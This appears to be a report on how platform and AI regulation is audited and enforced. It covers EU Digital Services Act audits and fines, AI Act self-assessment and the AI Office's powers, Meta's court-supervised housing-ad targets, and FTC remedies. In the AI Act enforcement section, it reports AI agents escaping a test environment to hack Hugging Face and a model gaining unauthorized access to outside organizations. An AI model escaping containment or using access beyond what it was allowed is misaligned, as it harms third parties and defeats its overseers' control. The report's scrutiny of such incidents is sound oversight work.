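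The guidelines are good evidence for this reply, but the rising share of positive conclusions is weaker. Like the falling deficiency rate in US financial audits, the rise could reflect more lenient checks, or companies may have learned which documents auditors want. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in presenting the system as a success. Nobody has repeated a random sample of the platform auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did for audits in Gujarat.

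Solarova and colleagues propose a different kind of test, in which auditors would create artificial users, such as a 15-year-old interested in sports, let them browse the platform, and record which posts and advertisements it shows them. Auditors could repeat the test through the year, since platforms keep changing their algorithms. Small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can alter the results, so auditors would need common methods to make their findings comparable.

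### The Commission's powers

The Commission can investigate a company without waiting for an audit. It can demand information, interview people, inspect the company's premises and require explanations of its algorithms. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and may then publish preliminary findings, to which the company can reply. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the company may end the case by offering binding commitments to change its practices, which works like a settlement. Otherwise the Commission can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, with further penalties for every day that the company disobeys. Suspending a service is much harder and requires a court.

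The platforms fund the Commission's supervision through a yearly fee, which the Act caps at 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income. Each platform also pays its auditor directly. A levy of this kind could pay for auditors chosen by the Commission, but the EU uses it only for the Commission's own supervision.

According to KPMG, the Commission had sent 58 information requests by January 2026, and 15 of them had led to investigations. The Commission issued its first fine on December 5, 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading users with its paid "verified" check marks, keeping an inadequate public database of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to public data. It was still investigating X's handling of systemic risks.

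In 2026 the Commission imposed larger fines, €200 million on Temu and then, in July, €550 million on AliExpress, the largest under the Act up to that point, as Corder (2026) reported for the Associated Press. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), AliExpress had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk that sellers would offer illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that sellers could get around the site's checks and that the breaches continued until at least June 2025. The Commission treated the risk assessment failures as particularly serious, but reduced the fine partly because the law was new.

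The AliExpress fine shows that the Commission can enforce even the Act's vaguest duties. A company that files a risk assessment every year can still receive a heavy fine if the assessment is poor.

### Did the audits find the violations?

In most of the main cases, the auditor had reached no conclusion on the duties in question.

| Company | What the Commission did | What the auditors had concluded |
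|---|---|---|
| X | Fined it for misleading check marks, its advertising database and researcher access (December 2025) | BDO's 2025 report had no negative conclusions on any duty |
| TikTok | Accepted binding commitments on advertising transparency | KPMG skipped the main duty to keep an advertising database in the first round |
| Temu | Fined it €200 million (2026) | Temu had published no audit by December 2025 |
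| AliExpress | Fined it for poor risk assessment and mitigation (July 2026) | KPMG gave no opinion on these duties in the first round |
| Meta | Accepted commitments on reporting illegal content and handling complaints (November 2026) | EY skipped several of these duties at Facebook in the first round |
| Meta | Issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements (December 2026) | EY gave no opinion on the risk duties in the first round |

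The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, months before the first audit report, and its case against Meta in April 2024, before Meta's first audit came out. For AliExpress and TikTok, the auditors cited the Commission's investigation as their reason for not reaching a conclusion. The audits therefore did not prompt these investigations, although they may have supplied evidence later. Outsiders can't tell how much the Commission used the audits.

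This comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors, who could not have found anything before the audits began. The more telling problem is that they stepped back once the Commission started to investigate. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but that the risk remained largely unchanged over four yearly risk assessments. Millions of these advertisements had been seen billions of times in the EU. An auditor could have compared the four assessments and asked why the measures were not working. Meta can still contest these findings.

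Users are another source of information. The Dutch regulator ACM stressed in *European Commission imposes fine of 550 million euros on AliExpress* that users' reports and complaints remain important. Someone who buys a counterfeit charger has something to report, unlike most rejected job applicants in New York. Users can report problems, but Peers notes that EU case law has not yet established whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching the Act.

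### Data access for researchers

Under Article 40 of the Act, outside researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can get access to data that is already public. The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect only on October 29, 2025. KPMG found that platforms had written procedures for such requests but had received none during the second audit period. No auditor reached a negative conclusion on data access in that round, but the Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers.

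An auditor who checks only that a platform explains its recommendations could miss explanations that are false. One study, cited by Solarova and colleagues, used TikTok test accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to them.

These methods will soon matter for chatbots too. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, reports that OpenAI must comply by the end of December. Under the audit rules, its first audit report is due within a year of that date. The auditor will have to decide whether OpenAI has adequately assessed the risks of a system that can give two people different answers to the same question, and there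 is no settled benchmark for that yet.

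## Self-assessment and supervision under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires much less outside auditing than the Digital Services Act does. A large platform must pay for an independent audit every year, but most makers of high-risk AI systems will check their own compliance and sign a declaration before they start selling. Public authorities can intervene afterwards, including with fines and recalls. For now these powers matter mainly for chatbots and the models behind them, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

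### The tiers and the new dates

In *The European Union's AI Act*, the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung (2025) count five tiers: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems subject to transparency rules, software with no new duties, and general-purpose models. The banned practices include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

The Act defines two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, hiring, credit, welfare, policing and migration. Annex I covers products that other safety laws already regulate, such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

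The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to delay high-risk duties. The stated reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. According to the law firm Cobalt, the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III were due to begin.

| Date | What begins to apply |
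|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and most transparency duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally August 2026) |
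| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products (originally August 2027) |

A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

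### How a maker checks itself

Suppose a specialist firm makes the bank's loan software and sells it to banks across the EU. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, so from December 2027 the firm will have to prepare several things before it sells a new product.

A firm that provides a high-risk AI system must have a risk management system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The firm reduces these risks and then judges whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". It must also examine its training data for bias and test the software against metrics and thresholds that it chose in advance. It records the design, data and tests in a technical file. The firm also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for all this work.

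The conformity assessment comes next. As Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* shows, the firm does all the checking:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its technical file to assess whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the software, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match the file.

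No outsider has to read the file before the firm signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules, and registers the software in an EU database.

Suppose the firm's tests show that the software rejects 12 percent of women who would have repaid their loans and 9 percent of men who would have. The AI Act sets no limit on this gap. The firm could record it, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and sign the declaration of conformity. An authority might later disagree, and a court might find that the software breaks discrimination law, but only if someone investigated.

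A maker can avoid these duties by treating a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk, if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. It must still document its reasoning and register the system, though the omnibus shortened the registration entry. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, which probably rules out the loan software.

### When an outside body does the checking

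A notified body is an organization, usually private, that a national authority has approved to assess products. Whether a maker needs one depends on the AI system.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit | The maker |
| Biometrics, if the maker has fully applied official standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
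| Biometrics, if the standards don't exist or the maker has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Annex I products | Whoever the law for that product requires |

The official standards in the table are mainly "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *Article 43* page explains that the choice open to makers of biometric systems depends on these standards or on substitute specifications from the Commission. If neither is ready by December 2027, every new biometric system will need an outside check.

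The omnibus clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself require a check by a notified body. If the product's own safety law lets the manufacturer skip that check by following standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also follows standards that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Under the outside procedure in Annex VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, then monitors the quality system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. The notified body can demand more tests, and must run its own if the maker's tests do not satisfy it. This is a third-party audit, but the maker normally chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as in New York.

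The omnibus changes this for a small group of systems. If the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, supervises a system that needs an outside check, the Commission will assign the check to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The maker still pays the notified body directly. If the work is poor, the Commission can withdraw the assignment immediately.

Gujarat's pollution audits have worked similarly since 2015, with plants paying auditors they did not choose. The omnibus does not require two of Gujarat's safeguards, random assignment and repeat tests. The EU version will also apply to few systems, mostly biometric ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority replaces the notified body.

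### National authorities and complaints

Each EU country must name market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. They can demand a maker's technical file and, if other methods fail, its training data and the model itself. In exceptional cases they can see the source code. They can also order a maker to withdraw or recall a system.

Smuha and Yeung object that these authorities mostly react to problems. They play no part before a system is sold, and they may evaluate it only if they have "sufficient reasons" to think it presents a risk. This condition may be less of an obstacle in practice, since the EU's general law on product checks also covers AI systems and expects authorities to check samples of products.

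A bigger problem is that many countries were late in naming their authorities. Countries had to name a contact point for this work by August 2025, but only eight had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in August 2026 that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*).

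Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documents that companies keep under the Act. Under the omnibus, their requests now go through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for the documents if necessary. An equality body in a country with no working authority could therefore be unable to get them, unless another law lets it approach the company directly.

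Article 85 lets anyone complain to the authority about a suspected violation. Article 86 covers most kinds of Annex III system and lets a person demand an explanation if a decision that relied on one has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The bank would have to explain the software's role and the main elements of its decision. It would also have to tell applicants that it uses such a system, something rejected job applicants in New York often never learn. Because these rights concern high-risk systems, they will probably be of little use before December 2027.

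Neither article provides for compensation. An applicant who is refused a mortgage because of a faulty score can complain and ask why, but must use other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, to recover money.

### The AI Office's powers

Only the AI Office can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. All makers of these models must keep technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

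Gao lists four main powers that the AI Office has had over these companies since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), and it can evaluate a model and obtain the access needed to do so (Article 92). It can also order corrective measures, including taking a model off the market (Article 93), and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the evaluation power extends to unreleased models.

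The omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of many finished products. The AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. ChatGPT belongs to both groups. For these systems, the AI Office can enter company premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses to cooperate may have to pay up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

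For AI on large platforms, the omnibus treats the risk assessments and yearly audits under the Digital Services Act as the starting point for supervision. But officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. They can read the published audit reports, but the confidential evidence behind them may not be available for an AI Act case.

### The Code of Practice

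The Act allows makers of general-purpose models to run their own evaluations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, calls for more than self-evaluation. Signing is voluntary, but companies can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own tests. Companies choose these evaluators themselves. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception reflects how few such evaluators exist, but it also allows models to go without an outside evaluation because of that shortage.

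The Code also sets deadlines for a first report after a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. The company has 2 days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health. These deadlines are easy to check, at least after an incident becomes public. Outside evaluations are harder to judge because the Code leaves much open about what counts as an adequate test.

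### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, found the Office's approach before August very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered both safety and copyright.

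Two incidents that summer tested the new powers. OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model from Anthropic, another leading US developer, gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

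The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

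Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. If an unreleased model breaks out of a test environment, the company could argue that the rules did not yet apply to it. This could be a serious gap, since a dangerous model can do damage before it goes on the market.

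In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By late November, however, it had apparently only asked questions. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, signatories including the AI researcher Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

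The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is roughly one person for each company that received a letter. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. The omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

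### Delegation to the companies

Smuha and Yeung's main objection is that the Act leaves its most important decisions to the companies it regulates. A company identifies the risks of its own system, decides which are acceptable and checks its own work, although other people will suffer if it is wrong. They call this "meta-regulation", where the law regulates a company's internal controls and officials supervise those controls from a distance. Yeung was a member of the expert group that advised the Commission before it drafted the law, and Smuha coordinated the group. The Commission did not take all of the group's advice.

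They are also skeptical of harmonised standards. A maker that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the Act, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise, so in practice the standards will largely determine how much protection people get. Large companies can afford to send experts to the committees that write them, while civil society groups struggle to take part. Most of the experts are engineers, who may know how to measure a system's accuracy but not when an interference with privacy is justified.

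To support their case, Smuha and Yeung cite Larson and Jordan, who compared toy recalls over two years in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, and in the United States, which requires independent testing. Recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. This suggests that self-certification lets more unsafe toys onto the market. But recalls also depend on how many unsafe toys are caught, and stricter inspectors or different rules could explain part of the gap.

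The other example shows that an outside check can fail too. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required. About 40,000 women in France received them, and perhaps ten times as many worldwide. A reputable German notified body had certified the implants. Under the procedure PIP had chosen, the certifier audited the company's quality management system and did not have to inspect the implants. Requiring a notified body to certify every high-risk AI system would therefore not be enough unless it also tested the system.

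### Duties that a company can file

Ian Gauci, a partner at a Maltese law firm, makes a related argument in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blog. He builds on work by the scholars Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, who argue that the Act is written in the language of rights but functions as risk management. Gauci writes, "The obligations that bite hardest are those you can audit." These are mostly duties to produce records, such as risk management plans, technical documentation, registrations and declarations.

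Gauci's best example is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some companies must complete before they use certain high-risk systems. Under the GDPR, a company must consult the data protection authority before going ahead if its own assessment shows that a high risk to people remains despite its precautions. Under the AI Act, the organisation using the system must notify the relevant authority of the results but does not need to wait for an answer. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for documents and tests, but none can stop a system on rights grounds alone.

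It helps that auditors can check these duties, since a rule that nobody can check is hard to enforce. The easiest thing to check, though, is whether a document exists. An inspector can confirm in minutes that the loan software has a risk management plan, but needs data and expertise to find out whether the software treats women fairly. An understaffed authority will be tempted to check only that the plan exists.

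Gauci advises companies to build "an evidence machine" rather than wait for courts to develop the law on rights. This is sensible for a company that wants to avoid fines, but it also illustrates the problem, because companies would produce the evidence mainly to satisfy inspectors.

### The case for the Act's approach

The Act's bans apply regardless of what risk a company considers acceptable. A shop may not use software to read its cashiers' emotions, even with a good impact assessment, unless the purpose is medical or related to safety. Some bans are less strict. Police may use live facial recognition in public for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, if a judge or independent authority approves.

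The new ban on sexual images also combines a fixed rule with a judgment about risk. Under the omnibus, a company may not sell a program intended to undress people in photographs without their consent. A general image generator is illegal only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. An auditor could test compliance by trying to make the images, so the ban is easier to check than most of the high-risk duties.

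The fines are large enough to matter. Violating a ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and for most other violations the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent, again whichever is higher. The omnibus reduced the second maximum to the lower of the two figures for "small mid-caps", companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized. For one with a turnover of €100 million, it fell from €15 million to €3 million. But the expected penalty also depends on the chance of detection, which is the weakest part of the system while authorities have few staff.

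Product-safety methods have practical advantages. The EU has used this approach since 1985 to open its market to goods from every member country without having officials approve each product. By signing, the maker takes responsibility for the product. The technical file also gives inspectors a starting point after an accident or complaint. Without the file, an authority investigating the loan software would have to reconstruct how the firm built and tested it.

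These methods should work best for things that engineers can measure, such as whether a medical device detects tumors accurately or a system resists hackers. A good standard could give auditors the clear criteria they lack in much of AI. Smuha and Yeung doubt that anyone can write such a standard for fundamental rights, because whether an interference is justified depends on the circumstances. Their doubt is reasonable, but a standard could still cover the parts of a right that can be measured. For example, it could require makers to report how often the loan software wrongly rejects men and how often it wrongly rejects women.

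The Commission can extend mandatory outside checks to more of the Annex III list without a new law. Welfare, policing and migration would be reasonable places to start, because the people affected usually cannot choose another provider. But the checks would need notified bodies that understand both the technology and the rights at stake. The omnibus cites delays in setting up national conformity assessment as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

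## Court-supervised checks on Meta's housing advertisements

A court-approved settlement in the United States limited how unequal an AI system's results could be for men and women, or for people of different races, in housing advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. The EU's AI Act sets no such limits. Under the settlement, from January 2023 to June 2026, Meta had to meet numeric targets, an outside firm had to check the figures every four months, and a judge could settle disputes.

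### How the case began

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults who live near a new apartment building. Meta's software then decides which of those people see the ad. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues studied this second step in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by buying ads and recording who saw them. They found that the software could show an ad disproportionately to people of one sex or race, even when the advertiser had chosen a broad and inclusive audience. This also happened with ads for jobs and housing.

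Nobody has to intend this result. As Imana, Shen and colleagues explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), ads compete in an auction for each space on a user's screen, and the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of $10 per click and a quality score worth 5 cents. The software predicts that 2 percent of women and 1 percent of men will click. The ad is worth 25 cents when the user is a woman ($10 × 0.02 + $0.05) and 15 cents when the user is a man. If a rival ad is worth 20 cents in both cases, women see the apartment ad and men see the rival ad.

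The government's case started in August 2018, when an official of the US housing department filed a complaint under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and in advertisements for it. According to *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a case summary in the Clearinghouse's online library of civil rights cases, the government objected to Meta letting advertisers include or exclude people by protected traits, offering a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and using delivery software that relied partly on protected traits.

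The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, and filed a settlement the same day. The case was the department's first about algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads and to keep the targeting restrictions it had accepted in 2019, when it settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. A penalty that small could hardly have deterred Meta, so the settlement's value lay in the changes to the ad delivery software.

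### Variance and the targets

Meta built a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people eligible to see a housing ad with those who actually see it. For sex and for estimated race, the system calculates:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

The delivered share is a group's share of the ad's impressions, which are the times the ad appeared on a screen. The eligible share is the group's share of all ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days, so heavy users count for more.

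Suppose women and men each have an eligible share of 50 percent. The apartment ad appears 2,000 times, 1,240 times to women (62 percent) and 760 times to men (38 percent). The variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12, or 12 percent. To remove it, Meta would have to move 12 percent of the impressions, or 240, from women to men.

The system does this by changing the bid. If it raised the $10 bid to $16 for some of the men, the ad would be worth 21 cents and would beat the competing ad. The software uses a numerical profile of the user and the latest measurement of variance to determine whether to raise or lower the bid. It doesn't receive the user's sex or race directly. Users report their own sex, while Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, using census statistics.

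The 2022 settlement left the targets blank. If the two sides had not agreed on numbers, the settlement would have become void and both would have returned to their earlier legal positions. They reached agreement in January 2023, after a short extension. In a letter to the judge, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets that rose in three steps until the end of that year. The final targets set the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit:

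| Limit on variance | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions | All ads with at least 300 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 56.8% |

These targets let a reviewer determine whether Meta had passed, whereas New York City's bias audits report an impact ratio with no pass mark. The targets were also fairly lenient, since nearly a fifth of the larger ads could exceed even the 10 percent limit for race.

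### The reviewer and the judge

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) let Meta propose a reviewer and required Meta to pay the fees. The government could reject the candidate and suggest another, and the court would choose if the two sides could not agree. Neither side could propose anyone who had already worked for it on the case. They chose Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Meta had less control than an ordinary audit client because it could not replace a strict reviewer on its own.

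Meta had to give Guidehouse the information "necessary to verify compliance". If they disagreed about what was necessary, the dispute went through two rounds of talks and then to the judge. If Meta missed the targets in one four-month period, it had to explain the cause and describe its repairs. After two failures in a row, either side could start the formal dispute procedure, and the court could eventually impose any remedy the law allowed. A persistent failure could therefore have lasted most of a year before it reached the judge.

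### Five reports, all positive

Guidehouse verified Meta's compliance in all five reports that the Justice Department lists on its web page *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions improved over time. The first column gives each period's lower target in brackets.

| Limit on variance | January–April 2023 | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
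| Sex, 10% or less | 89.7% (82.6%) | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 81.6% (73.2%) | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 77.2% (72.2%) | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.7% (54.3%) | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated every result from Meta's totals for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. The match shows that Meta calculated its results correctly from those totals, but not that the totals were right. Guidehouse could not see the individual records, so it also tested Meta's method on a made-up set of users and ads.

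One of these tests examined the effect of the random noise that Meta adds to its race estimates to protect privacy. In the first report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the noise raised the average variance of the invented ads from 5.0 to 6.7 percent and cut the share of ads within the 5 percent limit from 54.2 to 32.9 percent. On average, the noise made Meta look worse than it was. But the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent over 30 runs on the same data, so the measurement is unreliable for any single ad.

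While looking into Guidehouse's results, Meta discovered that some of the user samples it draws to estimate the eligible audience were too small. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that in late 2023, about 10 percent of the samples contained less than three-quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse had data for only about five weeks, extended its estimate to the full four months, and concluded that Meta had still met the targets. Meta had beaten the race targets by only 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, so a larger error could have changed that conclusion. Guidehouse found that the sampling met its standard by the middle of 2024.

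### An independent test with $20 ads

Guidehouse placed no ads of its own and received no information on costs. Imana and colleagues placed ads with the same access as any other customer. Aleksandra Korolova, one of those colleagues, had also worked on the 2019 study.

The researchers ran 36 pairs of ads. Each pair had two copies of the same ad, one labeled as a housing ad, which switches on the Variance Reduction System, and one unlabeled. Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label, so they used ads for other things, such as hair products, golf and universities. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. They built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list people's race and sex.

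The system reduced variance. For race, all 18 unlabeled ads exceeded the 10 percent limit, and all 18 labeled copies were below it. The effect for sex was smaller because most ads were already within 5 percent. But Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average results of the labeled ads, a method that partly assumes the system works.

The side effects don't depend on that assumption. Labeled ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad, including the group the system was supposed to help. Researchers call this "leveling down" because it closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off.

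This loss seems avoidable. The researchers also split the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. These usually reached more people in every group than a single labeled ad did. Imana and colleagues do not present this as a finished solution. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to do the sorting, which might raise new legal questions.

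The settlement's terms had gaps too. They measured variance by impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance. They also gave every ad equal weight. Using data on nearly 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19 percent of ads, as the 10 percent limit for race would allow, could leave 78.9 percent of impressions uncontrolled. The researchers did not show that Meta did this, and Guidehouse's data could have helped to check whether it did.

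### Legal duty and voluntary promise

In 2023 Meta extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, which the settlement did not cover. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, called the extension another important step for fairness. Imana and colleagues tested the system with the hair product ad. Without the system, 60 to 65 percent of the ad's audience was Black. With the housing label, the share fell to 43 or 44 percent, but with the job or credit label it was still 55 to 60 percent.

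The test was small, with one ad and three audiences. Still, Meta was running what it described as the same system, and the system worked much better for housing ads, where a court could enforce numerical targets. Meta published no targets for job and credit ads, so nobody had a published standard for judging its results there.

The Justice Department also had an advantage that many AI regulators lack, because the Fair Housing Act already prohibited discrimination. The government did not have to pass an AI law or prove that Meta's risk assessment was inadequate. It could work with Meta's engineers to turn a broad prohibition into a numerical standard for one system. This took more than four years from the first complaint.

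The settlement set targets only for Meta's housing ads. The targets covered sex and race, although the Act also protects religion, disability, national origin and families with children. The settlement provided no compensation to people who had missed ads for homes, most of whom could never have known they had missed them. When the department announced the targets in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, its officials hoped that other technology companies would follow Meta's lead, but the settlement did not require them to.

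The settlement was also set to expire on June 27, 2026, with no clause for automatic renewal. The court's power to enforce it and Guidehouse's duty to check compliance ended with the term. As of November 2025, the Clearinghouse's docket showed no request for an extension and no filings since January 2023. Unless the two sides later agreed otherwise, Meta has been free since June 2026 to weaken the system or switch it off.

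The public record ends even earlier. The term included ten full reporting periods, but the Justice Department's page, last updated in January 2025, lists reports for only the first five. Outsiders could still run their own test as long as Meta keeps the housing label. The 36 pairs of ads had a combined budget of $1,440.

### Deleted models and a five-year ban

The FTC has used two other remedies that do not need a numeric target. The first is making a company delete a model. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, it told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. It then used some of their photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The FTC's 2021 order made Everalbum delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, as well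 as the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

Unlike a modest fine, deletion removes the benefit of breaking the rules. It is hard to verify, though, because a company can copy a model in minutes. The order relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied. Deletion also fits only cases where the company obtained its data improperly. Meta could have trained its delivery software on lawfully collected data and still have skewed who saw an apartment ad.

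In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid had used it in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods, and that employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. The order required the company to test any similar system it used after the ban for accuracy and bias, and to stop using it if it could not control the risks.

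A ban is the easiest of these remedies to check, since an inspector only has to see whether the system is running. It also protects people immediately, without years of negotiation over a formula. But a ban would have been a poor fit for Meta's housing ads, because people looking for a home benefit from seeing them. The Rite Aid ban could serve as a warning to other retailers, but it applied to only one company, which closed its last stores in 2025, long before the five years were up.

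### Federal retreat and state lawsuits

All of these remedies depended on federal agencies being willing to bring the cases. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to claims of disparate impact, which require no proof of intent. The Meta lawsuit rested partly on a disparate impact claim, which is usually the most practical kind to bring against software because intent is hard to prove when an algorithm makes the decisions. In December 2025 the FTC, citing the administration's AI policy, also canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews.

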